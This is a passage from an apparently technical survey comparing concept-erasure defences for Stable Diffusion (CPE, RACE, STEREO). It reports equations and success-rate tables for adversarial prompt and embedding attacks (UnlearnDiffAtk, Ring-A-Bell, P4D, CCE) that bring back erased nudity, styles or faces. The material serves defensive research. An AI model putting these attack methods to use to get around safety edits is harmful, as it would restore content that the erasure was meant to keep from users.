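The shortcut also narrows the search. An input like "jeep" could produce an image of a car through keys and values unlike those for "car", but CPE's attack does not optimize for such inputs. Receler's attack could in principle find them because it compares noise predictions, which are closer to the finished picture.

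### Erasing celebrities and artists' styles

Lee and colleagues ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the first, they erased 50 celebrities together and generated 25 images of each, using five prompt templates and five random seeds. They generated images the same way for 100 other celebrities and 100 artists' styles, and also tested 64 character names and the COCO captions. In a second experiment, they erased 100 styles. They used a celebrity detector to judge the faces and CLIP scores to judge the styles.

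| Method | Celebrities erased: targets recognised (%) | Celebrities erased: others recognised (%) | Styles erased: CLIP score, targets | Styles erased: CLIP score, other styles | Styles erased: celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 91.35 | 90.86 | 29.63 | 28.96 | 90.86 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 59.98 | 56.00 | 28.20 | 28.90 | 86.46 |
| ESD-x | 7.30 | 10.39 | 20.89 | 21.21 | 81.41 |
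| ESD-u | 21.20 | 28.16 | 19.66 | 19.55 | 29.28 |
| UCE | 0.09 | 34.42 | 21.31 | 25.70 | 3.71 |
| MACE | 3.29 | 84.64 | 22.59 | 28.58 | 10.79 |
| CPE | 0.37 | 88.26 | 20.67 | 28.95 | 89.80 |

CPE is the only method that does well in every column. UCE erases celebrities slightly more thoroughly, but its FID on COCO captions rises from 14.04 to 97.09, so it has damaged pictures of every kind. CPE's FID rises only to 14.13.

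MACE keeps 84.64% of the other celebrities recognisable when it erases celebrities, but only 10.79% when it erases styles. Its anchors included celebrities in the celebrity task, but were artists and COCO captions in the style task. From the linearity argument, we would expect this drop for concepts that are not among the anchors.

CPE's figure of 88.26% is not fully independent of the anchors used in training. Lee and colleagues list the anchors for one celebrity, Hugh Jackman, and at least eight of them, including Keanu Reeves and Jason Statham, are also among the 100 people in the preservation test. The last column is better evidence. The anchors for erasing styles were artists and expressions for them, and CPE still kept 89.80% of celebrities recognisable.

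The same list also includes eight people who were to be erased, such as Bruce Willis. The module that erases Hugh Jackman learns to leave Bruce Willis unchanged, while another module erases Bruce Willis. He is still erased as long as his own module has the higher gate value.

Each celebrity prompt names one person, so the prompts don't test whether CPE can erase one face and keep another in the same picture, as GLoCE's main test does.

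### Explicit content and attacks

To remove explicit content, Lee and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 40. The next-best method, with 89, was RECE, which repeats UCE's edit against adversarial embeddings. Most of the other methods erased only "nudity". When CPE erased only that word, the count was 65, and the CLIP score on COCO captions was almost equal to the original model's (31.30 against 31.34).

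Lee and colleagues cite Receler but report no results for it in their tables. A rough comparison is possible because both papers start from the same count of exposed body parts and report almost the same figure for UCE. Receler's "nudity" eraser left 115 exposed body parts, compared with 65 for the one-word version of CPE. This suggests that CPE removes more nudity on ordinary prompts, but a proper comparison would run both in the same set-up.

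The attack tests used Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Method | Six celebrities, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, Ring-A-Bell | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 30.48 | 61.70 | 76.05 | 6 | 32 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 35.46 | 79.58 | 2 | 94 |
| MACE | 29.33 | 4.26 | 66.90 | 2 | 24 |
| RECE | – | 13.38 | 65.46 | 28 | 64 |
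| AdvUnlearn | – | – | 21.13 | – | 2 |
| CPE | 1.14 | 0.00 | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |

The white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk brings nudity back for 43 of the 142 prompts with CPE, compared with 30 for AdvUnlearn, which trains with the ESD loss on adversarial text embeddings. The Van Gogh tests had only 50 prompts each, so the true success rate could be several percent even where no attack succeeded. As with Receler, the tests don't include an attacker who feeds vectors straight to the U-Net.

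### What the gate and the attacks contribute

Lee and colleagues removed one component at a time and erased the 50 celebrities again:

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | Artists' styles, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CPE | 0.37 | 88.26 | 29.01 |
| Linear module without the gate | 9.83 | 83.96 | 25.64 |
| No anchoring loss | 0.07 | 72.54 | 28.12 |
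| No adversarial embeddings | 2.23 | 88.31 | 29.02 |

Removing the gate degrades images of other celebrities only moderately, since the anchors still protect them. It does much more damage to artists' styles, which were not among the anchors. Without the anchoring loss, the other celebrities degrade more than the artists' styles. The gate therefore seems to matter most for distant concepts and the anchors for close ones, which supports the linearity argument in a way the theorem alone could not. However, CPE normally uses gate values to pick one module per token, and ungated modules have no such values. Some of the damage from removing the gate may therefore come from all 50 modules acting on every prompt.

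On ordinary prompts, the adversarial embeddings make little difference. Against UnlearnDiffAtk they matter far more than the gate, as these success rates for nudity show:

| Module | Without adversarial embeddings (%) | With adversarial embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no gate | 79.58 | 52.82 |
| Gated | 82.39 | 30.28 |

A gate alone does not protect against an optimised prompt, and the attack succeeds slightly more often with a gate than without one. With adversarial training, the gated module becomes much more robust than the ungated one. Lee and colleagues expected the gate to need this training because its nonlinearity can limit the erasure to the few examples of the target used in training. The adversarial embeddings supply more examples, and the gate can learn to open for them without opening for everything else.

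## RACE: training against small changes to the concept's embedding

RACE, by Kim and colleagues, continues training the weights of an ESD model against an attack. The attack can make only small shifts to the concept's embedding, whereas the attacks in Receler and the Concept Pinpoint Eraser put no fixed limit on how far their vectors can move. RACE searches for each shift at a single timestep of image generation, which takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times.

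### Noise prediction as a classifier

The idea behind the low-compute search comes from *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023), which used Stable Diffusion to classify pictures without further training. Its method, Diffusion Classifier, adds noise to a picture, has the U-Net predict that noise once for each candidate label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. This works because a prompt that describes the picture helps the U-Net distinguish the picture from the noise.

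If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the errors into probabilities:

$$p(c_i\,|\,x) \approx \frac{\exp(-E_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-E_j)}, \qquad E_i = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_i, t)\|^2$$

The result is approximate because it uses the error in place of a likelihood that would take too much computation. Even the error takes a lot of computation, since it is an average over all timesteps and all possible noise. Identifying the breed of one cat or dog took 18 seconds on an RTX 3090 GPU, even though the program dropped unlikely breeds early. With 1,000 possible labels, one picture took about 1,000 seconds.

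Two of their observations suggest that a rougher estimate can be enough. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, the error varied widely with the random noise, but the gap between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier when both were tested on the same noise. Testing each label at a single timestep also gave useful accuracy on pets, and worked best near the middle, at timestep 500 of 1,000. With very little noise, the prompt probably adds nothing the picture doesn't already show, and with very heavy noise, little of the picture is left to match. Given more computation, however, evenly spaced timesteps worked better than repeating timestep 500 with fresh noise.

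Just as a classifier can compare prompts on a fixed picture, an attacker can fix a noisy latent and adjust the prompt's embedding until the model's noise-prediction error falls. Textual inversion works this way across all the timesteps. Kim and colleagues tested whether optimising at a single timestep would be enough. On an ESD model with "nudity" erased, they denoised as usual down to a chosen timestep, optimised a small perturbation of the embedding there, and kept it for the rest of the generation. The attack succeeded for roughly 40% to 60% of the I2P nudity prompts, depending on the timestep, compared with 80% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

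Attacks succeeded more often at timesteps above 500, though not necessarily because the search finds better perturbations there. Generation runs from timestep 1,000 down to zero, so a perturbation found at 900 acts on most of the process, while one found at 200 acts only on the end.

### The search and the weight update

RACE repeats the following steps 3,000 times for a style or explicit content and 2,000 times for an object:

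1. Draw random noise $n$ and a timestep $t$ between 1 and 1,000. Denoise $n$ as far as $t$, with the concept's name as the prompt, to get a latent $x_t$.
2. Fill a perturbation $\delta$, of the same size as the concept's embedding $c$, with random values between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. Adjust $\delta$ in ten steps so that the U-Net, given $c + \delta$, predicts $n$ more accurately.
4. Update the U-Net's weights once so that $c + \delta$ leads away from the concept.

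The third step uses projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-0.1,\,0.1]}\Big(\delta - 0.025\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\|n - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c+\delta, t)\|^2\big)\Big)$$

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number in $\delta$ moves by 0.025, a quarter of the bound, however strongly it affects the error. Clipping then moves any number outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. A number that starts at −0.06 and keeps moving upwards reaches 0.09 after six steps. The seventh would take it to 0.115, so it is clipped to 0.1. Ten steps can move a number by 0.25, more than the full width of the range, so the random start doesn't limit where the search can end.

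The search can adjust up to 59,136 numbers in an embedding (77 vectors of 768 numbers each), nearly five times as many as in Receler's soft prompt, but it can't move any of them more than 0.1 from its original value. If the numbers in a vector are typically around 1 in size, the vector can move by at most about a tenth of its length. The embedding of "jeep" is probably far outside this range around "car", so RACE can protect against such a prompt only if its changes to the weights carry over to embeddings that the search can't reach. The CCE attack has no such limit, and it still restores nudity in most of its attempts on a RACE model.

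The search is also less exact than the Diffusion Classifier. Li and colleagues add known noise to a real picture, but RACE has no picture of the concept, so it generates $x_t$ from $n$. With each denoising step, the noise remaining in the latent is less closely related to $n$. The error is therefore a good guide at high timesteps and probably a poorer one at low timesteps.

It is also unclear which network generates the latent, because the paper's algorithm doesn't specify one. Kim and colleagues use the erased model in their test of the single-timestep attack, but *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes RACE as using the original. The choice could matter because a model that has already lost the concept may produce latents with no trace of it, and the search would then be for embeddings that fit some other picture.

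### Why the frozen model keeps the clean embedding

The weight update uses the ESD loss with one substitution:

$$L_{\text{RACE}} = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c+\delta, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is the same target as in the ESD loss. The model in training, $\theta$, receives the perturbed embedding, while the frozen original, $\theta^*$, computes the target from the clean one. The training target at a given latent is therefore the same for every perturbation. In the running example, where the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "car", the target at strength 1 is always −0.1.

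If the frozen model also received $c + \delta$, the target would change with the perturbation. A perturbation that raised the frozen model's prediction to 0.8 would give a target of $0.2 - (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$. One that lowered it to 0.3 would give a target of 0.1, which would produce much weaker erasure.

The search selects $\delta$ for its effect on the edited model. In the original model, the same shift may add content unrelated to cars, and negative guidance would train the edited model to avoid that content too.

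Kim and colleagues compared the two versions with "nudity" as the target:

| Frozen model receives | Nudity on I2P prompts (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed embedding | 8 | 33.12 | 0.726 |
| Clean embedding | 5 | 25.16 | 0.745 |

The clean embedding does better on all three measures, with the main difference in image quality. ESD alone has an FID of 18.88, and adversarial training raises it by 14.24 with the perturbed embedding and by 6.28 with the clean one. Kim and colleagues explain that their loss maps the whole neighbourhood of the concept to a single null representation, which is consistent with a fixed target doing less damage. They report this comparison for only one concept, without a white-box attack.

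### The cost of the search and what it misses

For each perturbation, RACE computes ten gradients with respect to $\delta$ and one with respect to the weights. Over 3,000 iterations, this is 30,000 gradients for the attack and 3,000 for the erasure. If every attack step averaged the error over 50 timesteps, the attack would need 1.5 million gradients.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* gives running times of 72 minutes for RACE, including 30 for the attack, and 40 minutes for ESD. But it counts 1,000 adversarial embeddings for RACE, while the settings in Kim and colleagues' paper would produce 3,000 for nudity. At the same pace, 3,000 would take about three and a half hours, and RACE also needs a finished ESD model to start from. AdvUnlearn, which draws new noise and a new timestep at every attack step, took 1,170 minutes in the same comparison. Each new timestep requires another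 partly denoised latent, which adds to the running time even when the number of gradients stays the same.

The search that uses less computation found weaker attacks in one test in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The researchers stopped ESD training partway for "Van Gogh", "nudity" and "church", leaving part of each concept for the search to find. They then ran ten optimisation steps in three ways and generated 100 images with each. The table gives the CLIP score between these images and a description of the concept. A higher score means the search recovered more of the concept.

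| Search | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten timesteps at every step | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 | 26.22 |
| One new timestep at every step | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 | 24.97 |
| One timestep throughout, as in RACE | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 | 23.79 |

Keeping one timestep throughout gives the lowest score for all three concepts. For Van Gogh, changing the timestep at each step scores almost as high as the most thorough search. For nudity, it scores much lower than averaging over ten timesteps.

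The test only approximates RACE's attack. It takes ordinary gradient steps at a low learning rate and optimises the text encoder's input vectors, whereas RACE shifts the output vectors. RACE also draws a new timestep for every weight update, so over thousands of updates it trains against perturbations from the whole range of timesteps. The scores therefore show that each search is weak, but they don't measure how much robustness the finished model loses because of it.

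There is even less evidence for the choice of bound. In a supplementary table, Kim and colleagues list attack success rates for bounds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with 10 and 20 attack steps. They conclude that 0.2 is only slightly stronger than 0.1, that 20 steps add little, and that a stronger attack might harm image quality. The rows are labelled "RACE-Nudity" and so on, which would normally mean finished RACE models. But the table gives a success rate of 96% for nudity with the chosen settings, while the main results give at most 47% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 49% for P4D.

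The table might instead measure how well the tuning attack works on ESD models, so that higher figures would be better for RACE's training. That reading fits the surrounding discussion but not the earlier test, in which the single-timestep attack on ESD reached only about 60%. The rows for "church" with 20 steps and "golf ball" with 10 also have the same three values, which may be a copying error. The table is therefore not evidence that RACE fails against its own attack, and it gives little support for the bound of 0.1.

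### Results by concept

The table shows the main results that Kim and colleagues published in 2024. For explicit and harmful content, they used I2P prompts: 142 for nudity, 101 for violence and 98 for illegal acts. In each cell, the first figure is for ESD and the second is for RACE. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of prompts that bring the concept back.

| Erased concept | Plain prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
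|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4 → 0 | 26 → 0 | 36 → 4 | 19.16 → 20.65 |
| Nudity | 14 → 5 | 75 → 49 | 80 → 47 | 18.88 → 25.16 |
| Violence | 27 → 11 | 84 → 75 | 79 → 68 | 21.55 → 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 29 → 20 | 89 → 85 | 85 → 80 | 21.50 → 24.87 |
| Church | 16 → 2 | 58 → 26 | 68 → 38 | 19.68 → 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 4 → 0 | 16 → 10 | 16 → 6 | 20.64 → 25.38 |
| Parachute | 6 → 2 | 48 → 24 | 60 → 38 | 19.72 → 26.42 |

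RACE lowers the success rate of both attacks for every concept. Both attacks change the words of the prompt and neither has to stay within the box that RACE trains on, so some of the protection carries over to embeddings outside the box. For Van Gogh, few attacks still succeed. For nudity, the success rate falls by a large margin, 33 percentage points, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeds for about 67 of the 142 prompts, which is poor protection for a model whose weights anyone can download.

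Results on plain prompts are misleading for the harder concepts. RACE cuts violent images from 27% to 11% without an attack, but only from 84% to 75% under P4D. The black-box attack PEZ is a weak test because it already failed against ESD in at least 80% of cases for every concept.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* copies many of these figures but adds new runs for some concepts. In the new runs, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 24% with ESD to 10% with RACE for Picasso's style, from 42% to 14% for the fish "tench", and from 30% to 4% for "garbage truck". Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell only from 88% to 79% for violence. As in the earlier results, RACE did well on styles and objects but poorly on violence.

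### Why violence and illegal acts hold out

Kim and colleagues suspect that "violence" and "illegal act" poorly describe the images that people want to remove. To check this, they generated images from the I2P prompts with the original model and used CLIP to score how well each set matched its keyword. The scores were 0.658 for nudity, 0.533 for violence and 0.526 for illegal acts. The reductions under UnlearnDiffAtk follow the same order, at 33 points for nudity, 11 for violence and 5 for illegal acts.

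The explanation is plausible, since both the box and the training target depend on the keyword's embedding, and Receler has similar trouble with abstract words. But three concepts are very few for a correlation, and they differ in other ways. Nudity is more visually uniform than violence and is detected with NudeNet, while *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* uses the Q16 classifier for the other two concepts. A more direct test would be to erase "violence" through more specific words, such as "blood" or "stabbing", and repeat the attack. Kim and colleagues tried additional keywords only for nudity.

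The second possible explanation is that the search finds embeddings that don't represent the target concept. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* introduces S-GRACE, which also searches at a single timestep but adds a term meant to keep the embedding close in meaning to the concept. The researchers generated an image from each of the 32 adversarial embeddings that S-GRACE had found for each concept during training. The images for violence and illegal activity didn't show the concept in any round. The images for "church" and "Van Gogh" didn't show it in later rounds, though that is probably because the first two rounds had already erased nearly everything.

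Average CLIP scores don't distinguish these cases. Violence scored 22.62, higher than Van Gogh at 21.07 or church at 20.22, so the interpretation depends on looking at the images round by round. That interpretation is compatible with the keyword explanation, since a vague keyword would also give the search a poor starting point. But a vague keyword does not put a fixed limit on robustness, because S-GRACE does much better than RACE on violence, with an attack success rate of 38% under UnlearnDiffAtk against 68% for RACE. On illegal activity, S-GRACE still fails for 73% of prompts.

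### What robustness costs

FID gets worse for all seven concepts, rising by 1.49 for Van Gogh and by between 3.37 and 7.16 for the others. The largest increase is for violence, where RACE gains little robustness. The CLIP score falls for six of the seven concepts and rises very slightly for Van Gogh.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* later reported less damage to image quality from erasing nudity. On 30,000 COCO captions, FID was 14.36 with ESD and 16.05 with RACE, a difference of 1.69, compared with the 6.28 that Kim and colleagues found on 5,000 images. The number of images affects FID, and RACE may also have trained for fewer iterations in the later test. In that test, FID rose more for other concepts, from 15.15 with ESD to 18.94 with RACE for violence and from 18.17 to 26.13 for garbage trucks.

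Some of the damage falls on other recognisable objects. Kim and colleagues prompted the erased models for different classes with phrases like "an image of a parachute" and had an image classifier identify the results:

| Erased object | Other classes recognised, ESD (%) | Other classes recognised, RACE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 57 | 53 |
| Golf ball | 45 | 35 |
| Parachute | 57 | 41 |

They call the decrease slight, which is fair for "church" but not for "parachute". Their explanation is that the neighbourhood around a concept's embedding also contains parts of related concepts, so training on all of it changes those concepts too.

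*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, also reports a significant loss of image quality when adversarial training is added to erasure. AdvUnlearn counters this loss with a penalty computed on a selected set of prompts that the model should still follow, and it trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net. RACE's basic loss has no term that protects unrelated prompts.

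Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the method, one to recover image quality and one to strengthen the erasure. The first adds a penalty on the total size of the weight changes:

$$L = L_{\text{RACE}} + 0.1\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|_1$$

The second extends the erasure from "nudity" to "nude", "nsfw" and "bare", the three terms that CLIP's text encoder places closest to it.

| Version, "nudity" erased | Plain prompts (%) | P4D (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | CLIP score | FID |
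|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 | 75 | 80 | 0.7931 | 18.88 |
| RACE | 5 | 49 | 47 | 0.7452 | 25.16 |
| RACE with weight penalty | 7 | 60 | 62 | 0.7593 | 24.42 |
| RACE with added synonyms | 2 | 42 | 46 | 0.7201 | 30.97 |

The weight penalty is a poor trade-off on these figures. It loses 15 of the 33 points that RACE had gained against UnlearnDiffAtk and recovers only 0.74 of the 6.28 lost in FID, though it recovers a somewhat larger share of the loss in CLIP score. One likely reason is that $\theta^*$ denotes the original Stable Diffusion weights, from before ESD. The penalty therefore opposes every change from those weights equally, whether it erases nudity or spoils other pictures.

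Adding the synonyms lowers P4D's success rate by seven points but hardly helps against UnlearnDiffAtk, where one point is one or two prompts out of 142. FID rises by another 5.81, almost as much as RACE had already added to ESD. This may be partly due to the choice of synonyms. "Bare" also describes trees, walls and feet, and the loss trains the model to steer away from whatever it associates with the word.

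## STEREO: searching for adversarial prompts first, then erasing once

STEREO uses adversarial training only to collect prompts that bring the erased concept back. It then discards the adversarially trained model, returns to the original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and erases the concept once, against all the collected prompts. Receler, the Concept Pinpoint Eraser and RACE all keep the adversarially trained model. Srivatsan and colleagues released STEREO as a preprint in 2024 and presented a revised version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025.

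The STEREO paper argues against relying on adversarial training alone, because each round of erasure damages the model further and the search still misses some embeddings that restore the concept. *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* (2025), an article from co-author Karthik Nandakumar's university, MBZUAI, calls these embeddings blind spots.

Both problems appear in STEREO's first stage when it is used to erase nudity. After one erasure the images are still good, with an FID of 13.37 against 14.13 for the original model, but the CCE attack brings nudity back for 89.47% of prompts. After the last round, neither plain prompts nor Ring-A-Bell produces any nudity. But CCE still succeeds for 54.73% of prompts, and FID has risen to 50.32, far worse than for any of the RACE models. The CLIP score has fallen from 31.33 to 22.76.

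The preprint describes the model at this point as highly robust and gives its very poor images as the only reason to reject it. The abstract of the CVPR version also cites an incomplete search, which fits these figures better.

### Collecting the prompts

In each round of the first stage, the program makes a frozen copy of the current weights, then trains the model for 200 steps with negative guidance computed from the copy. Like ESD, it trains the cross-attention layers to erase a style and the other layers to erase nudity or an object.

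The preprint applies negative guidance to the plain difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. The CVPR version uses adaptive projected guidance, which Sadat, Hilliges and Weber developed to stop strong guidance from producing oversaturated pictures. It splits this difference into components parallel and perpendicular to the model's prediction for the prompt, then multiplies the parallel component by a factor $\alpha$. Roughly, the parallel component strengthens or weakens the existing prediction, while the perpendicular one changes its content.

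Next comes the attack. The program has a gallery of pictures of the concept, which the original model generated in advance. It adds a new token to the vocabulary and uses textual inversion to adjust that token's vector $v$, leaving the model fixed:

$$v_i^* = \arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_i}(x_t, [\hat p; v], t)\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a gallery picture's latent with the noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, $\theta_i$ are the weights after the $i$-th erasure, and $[\hat p; v]$ is a prompt that includes the new token. If a vector helps the erased model predict the noise in pictures of cars, some part of the network still connects it to cars. Any prompt that contains the new token can then serve as an adversarial prompt.

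STEREO's search adjusts only 768 numbers, compared with 12,288 in Receler's soft prompt and up to 59,136 in RACE's perturbation. But it runs for 3,000 steps, compared with Receler's 50 and RACE's 10, and nothing limits how far the vector can move. It also fits the vector to real examples of the concept, while Receler's attack is optimised to match the frozen model's noise predictions.

The program adds the new prompt to its collection, uses it in the next erasure, and repeats the procedure $K$ times. In the running example, suppose the first erasure lowers the prediction for "car" from 0.5 to −0.1, and the search finds a vector for which the model still predicts 0.45. With strength 1 and no rescaling of the parallel component, the next round's target for this vector is

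$$0.2 - (0.45 - 0.2) = -0.05$$

The second round needs the new vector because the frozen copy no longer links the plain word to cars. For "car", the copy now predicts −0.1, so negative guidance would set a target of $0.2 - (-0.1 - 0.2) = 0.5$ and teach the model to draw cars again. (The published algorithm writes the plain prompt in the loss for every round, but the accompanying text says that each learned prompt enters the next erasure.)

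STEREO's first stage computes its targets with a copy of the network that becomes more damaged in every round, whereas Receler and RACE always use the original. This may partly explain why image quality collapses.

Srivatsan and colleagues tried a simpler way to build the collection, erasing "church" together with its synonyms, but CCE still restored the concept. They attribute this to a lack of diverse and optimal alternatives among the synonyms. People choose synonyms for their meaning before training starts, whereas textual inversion finds a vector that works against the current weights, then another after the next erasure. The evidence for "church" is a set of example pictures without success rates, but adding synonyms to RACE also did little against UnlearnDiffAtk.

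### Erasing once from the original weights

The second stage keeps the prompts and discards the damaged model. For a prompt $p$, let $\Delta(p)$ be the change that the prompt makes to the original, frozen model's noise prediction. After the split into perpendicular and parallel components, the guidance from that prompt is

$$g(p) = (\eta - 1)\,\big(\Delta^{\perp}(p) + \alpha\,\Delta^{\parallel}(p)\big)$$

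The training target adds the guidance from an anchor prompt $p_a$ and subtracts the average guidance from the learned prompts:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) + g(p_a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(p_i^*)$$

At each step, the program draws an anchor at random from a list. It also draws a prompt $q$ from the collection, which includes the plain prompt, and trains the model to reach the target when given $q$:

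$$L_{\text{STEREO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, q, t) - \hat\epsilon\|^2$$

The preprint has the same structure, but multiplies the plain differences by $\eta$ and averages over all the anchors at every step.

An anchor prompt in STEREO contains the target concept. In Srivatsan and colleagues' example, the concept to erase is "parachute" and the anchor is "parachute in the sky". Subtracting the concept from the anchor should leave the sky. The Concept Pinpoint Eraser uses anchors differently, as separate concepts that its module must leave unchanged.

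As a simplified example, suppose that one of two numbers in the noise prediction matters only for cars and the other only for coastlines. The anchor is "a car on a coastal road". With $\eta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the guidance from a prompt $p$ is $\Delta(p)$.

| Input to the frozen model | Car number | Coast number |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Anchor prompt | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| First learned prompt | 0.55 | 0.20 |
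| Second learned prompt | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| **Resulting target** | **0.20** | **0.40** |

For the car number, the anchor adds 0.3 and the learned prompts subtract an average of 0.3, so the target equals the unconditional prediction. For the coast number, the anchor adds 0.2 and the learned prompts subtract nothing. After guidance at scale 7.5, the car number is 0.2 and the coast number is 1.7. If training succeeds, the prompt "car" pushes the image towards a coast and not towards a car.

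Because $q$ doesn't indicate which anchor the program has drawn, the model learns something close to the average over all the anchors. If the list had only one anchor, "car" would always lead to the same coast.

ESD's target for the car number was −0.1, below the unconditional prediction. STEREO's target here only cancels the concept, with no safety margin. If the anchor raised the car number to 0.6 instead of 0.5, the target would be 0.3 and the guided value 0.95, which favours cars. Adding the guidance from both learned prompts would bring the target back to −0.1, but Srivatsan and colleagues average it so that the negative guidance doesn't overpower the anchor.

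The learned prompts may also have side effects. The search fits each vector to a damaged model, and the loss doesn't ensure that the vector has the same effect in the original model. If a vector also produces rain in the original model, for example, the target will steer the model being trained away from rain. Kim and colleagues found that RACE damaged images more when the frozen model received perturbed embeddings. In STEREO the averaging should dilute such effects, and the target doesn't change with the choice of $q$.

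Srivatsan and colleagues generated the anchors by asking GPT-4 for 200 sentences per concept, each containing the target word and describing a different, factually correct background. Their examples for nudity place a nude figure in tall grass, in a rustic barn or among sand dunes. For Van Gogh's style, the anchors include titles of his paintings, such as *Sunflowers* and *Irises*, so subtracting the style should leave the subject. Some of the sentences for "tench", a freshwater fish, describe hardly any background. One is about anglers prizing the fish for its hard fight and elusive nature, and it seems to contain little to preserve once the fish is removed.

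The main reason to search before erasing is that damage done during the search doesn't carry over to the final model. The first stage can erase as aggressively as it needs to because the final erasure starts from an intact network. That erasure also uses all the prompts at once, so a later round can't undo an earlier one. But STEREO never attacks the final model. The learned prompts exploit weak points in intermediate models, and the final model may have different ones.

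### Why the older losses don't work as well

A simpler second stage would put the collected prompts into an existing loss. Srivatsan and colleagues tested this for erasing nudity with the ESD loss, which has only negative guidance, and with the loss from Ablating Concepts, which has only positive guidance towards a fixed replacement. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of prompts that produce nudity.

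| Second-stage loss | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.05 | 10.52 | 86.31 | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 | 30.23 |

Srivatsan and colleagues attribute the poor image quality to the ESD loss, which moves the model away from every collected prompt without giving it a target to move towards. This doesn't explain why CCE still succeeds for more than a third of the prompts with the ESD loss, while STEREO's gentler target reduces the success rate to 4.21%.

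The Ablating Concepts loss damages the images less but gives almost no protection against CCE. Srivatsan and colleagues argue that it only maps each learned prompt to the replacement, without fully erasing the concept. The attacker then only needs a vector that isn't among the collected prompts.

The comparison supports combining the two kinds of guidance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4's varied anchors, because Ablating Concepts uses a predefined replacement.

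### Results under attack

Srivatsan and colleagues tested STEREO on nudity, Van Gogh's style and tench. For nudity, they used the 95 I2P prompts with a nudity score above 50%, and counted an image as nude only if NudeNet found one of four explicit labels. UnlearnDiffAtk could change five tokens in each of these prompts. For Van Gogh's style and tench, it had 50 prompts per concept and could change three tokens in each. CCE learned a new vector for each erased model, using a different set of images from the one used in STEREO's training. The researchers added this vector to the 95 nudity prompts and generated 500 images for each of the other two concepts.

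In each cell, the first figure is for the untouched model and the second is for STEREO. Success rates are in percent.

| Erased concept | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 74.73 → 1.05 | 90.52 → 2.10 | 90.27 → 4.21 | 94.73 → 4.21 | 14.13 → 15.70 | 31.33 → 30.23 |
| Van Gogh | 78.0 → 0 | – | 90.0 → 0 | 68.0 → 17.0 | 14.13 → 16.19 | 31.33 → 30.76 |
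| Tench | 84.0 → 0 | – | 100 → 0 | 97.2 → 9.78 | 14.13 → 16.49 | 31.33 → 30.57 |

The two white-box attacks each succeed with four of the 95 prompts on the model with nudity erased. (One table in the paper gives this model an FID of 15.07, but the reported average across the three concepts fits 15.70.) CCE succeeds noticeably more often when the erased concept is the style or the fish.

The result for Van Gogh is weaker than it looks. The classifier recognises his style in only 68% of the images CCE produces from the untouched model, so the attack retains a quarter of its original success rate after STEREO. It retains about a tenth for tench and less than a twentieth for nudity. Srivatsan and colleagues also report an 88.89% improvement in average robustness over earlier methods, but that figure combines different concepts and baselines, so the separate success rates are more informative.

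STEREO cut NudeNet's count of exposed body parts on the full set of I2P prompts from 743 to 9. This is about the same as GLoCE at its higher strength and well below the counts for Receler and the Concept Pinpoint Eraser. Small differences in set-up could affect these comparisons, but STEREO is clearly among the most thorough methods on ordinary prompts.

The preprint compares STEREO with four erasure methods, and the CVPR version with seven: ESD, Ablating Concepts, UCE, MACE, RECE, RACE and AdvUnlearn. The last three were designed for robustness, so the later version is a much better test of the central claim. AdvUnlearn matches STEREO against the attacks that change words, but CCE succeeds against all seven on nudity at least 46% of the time.

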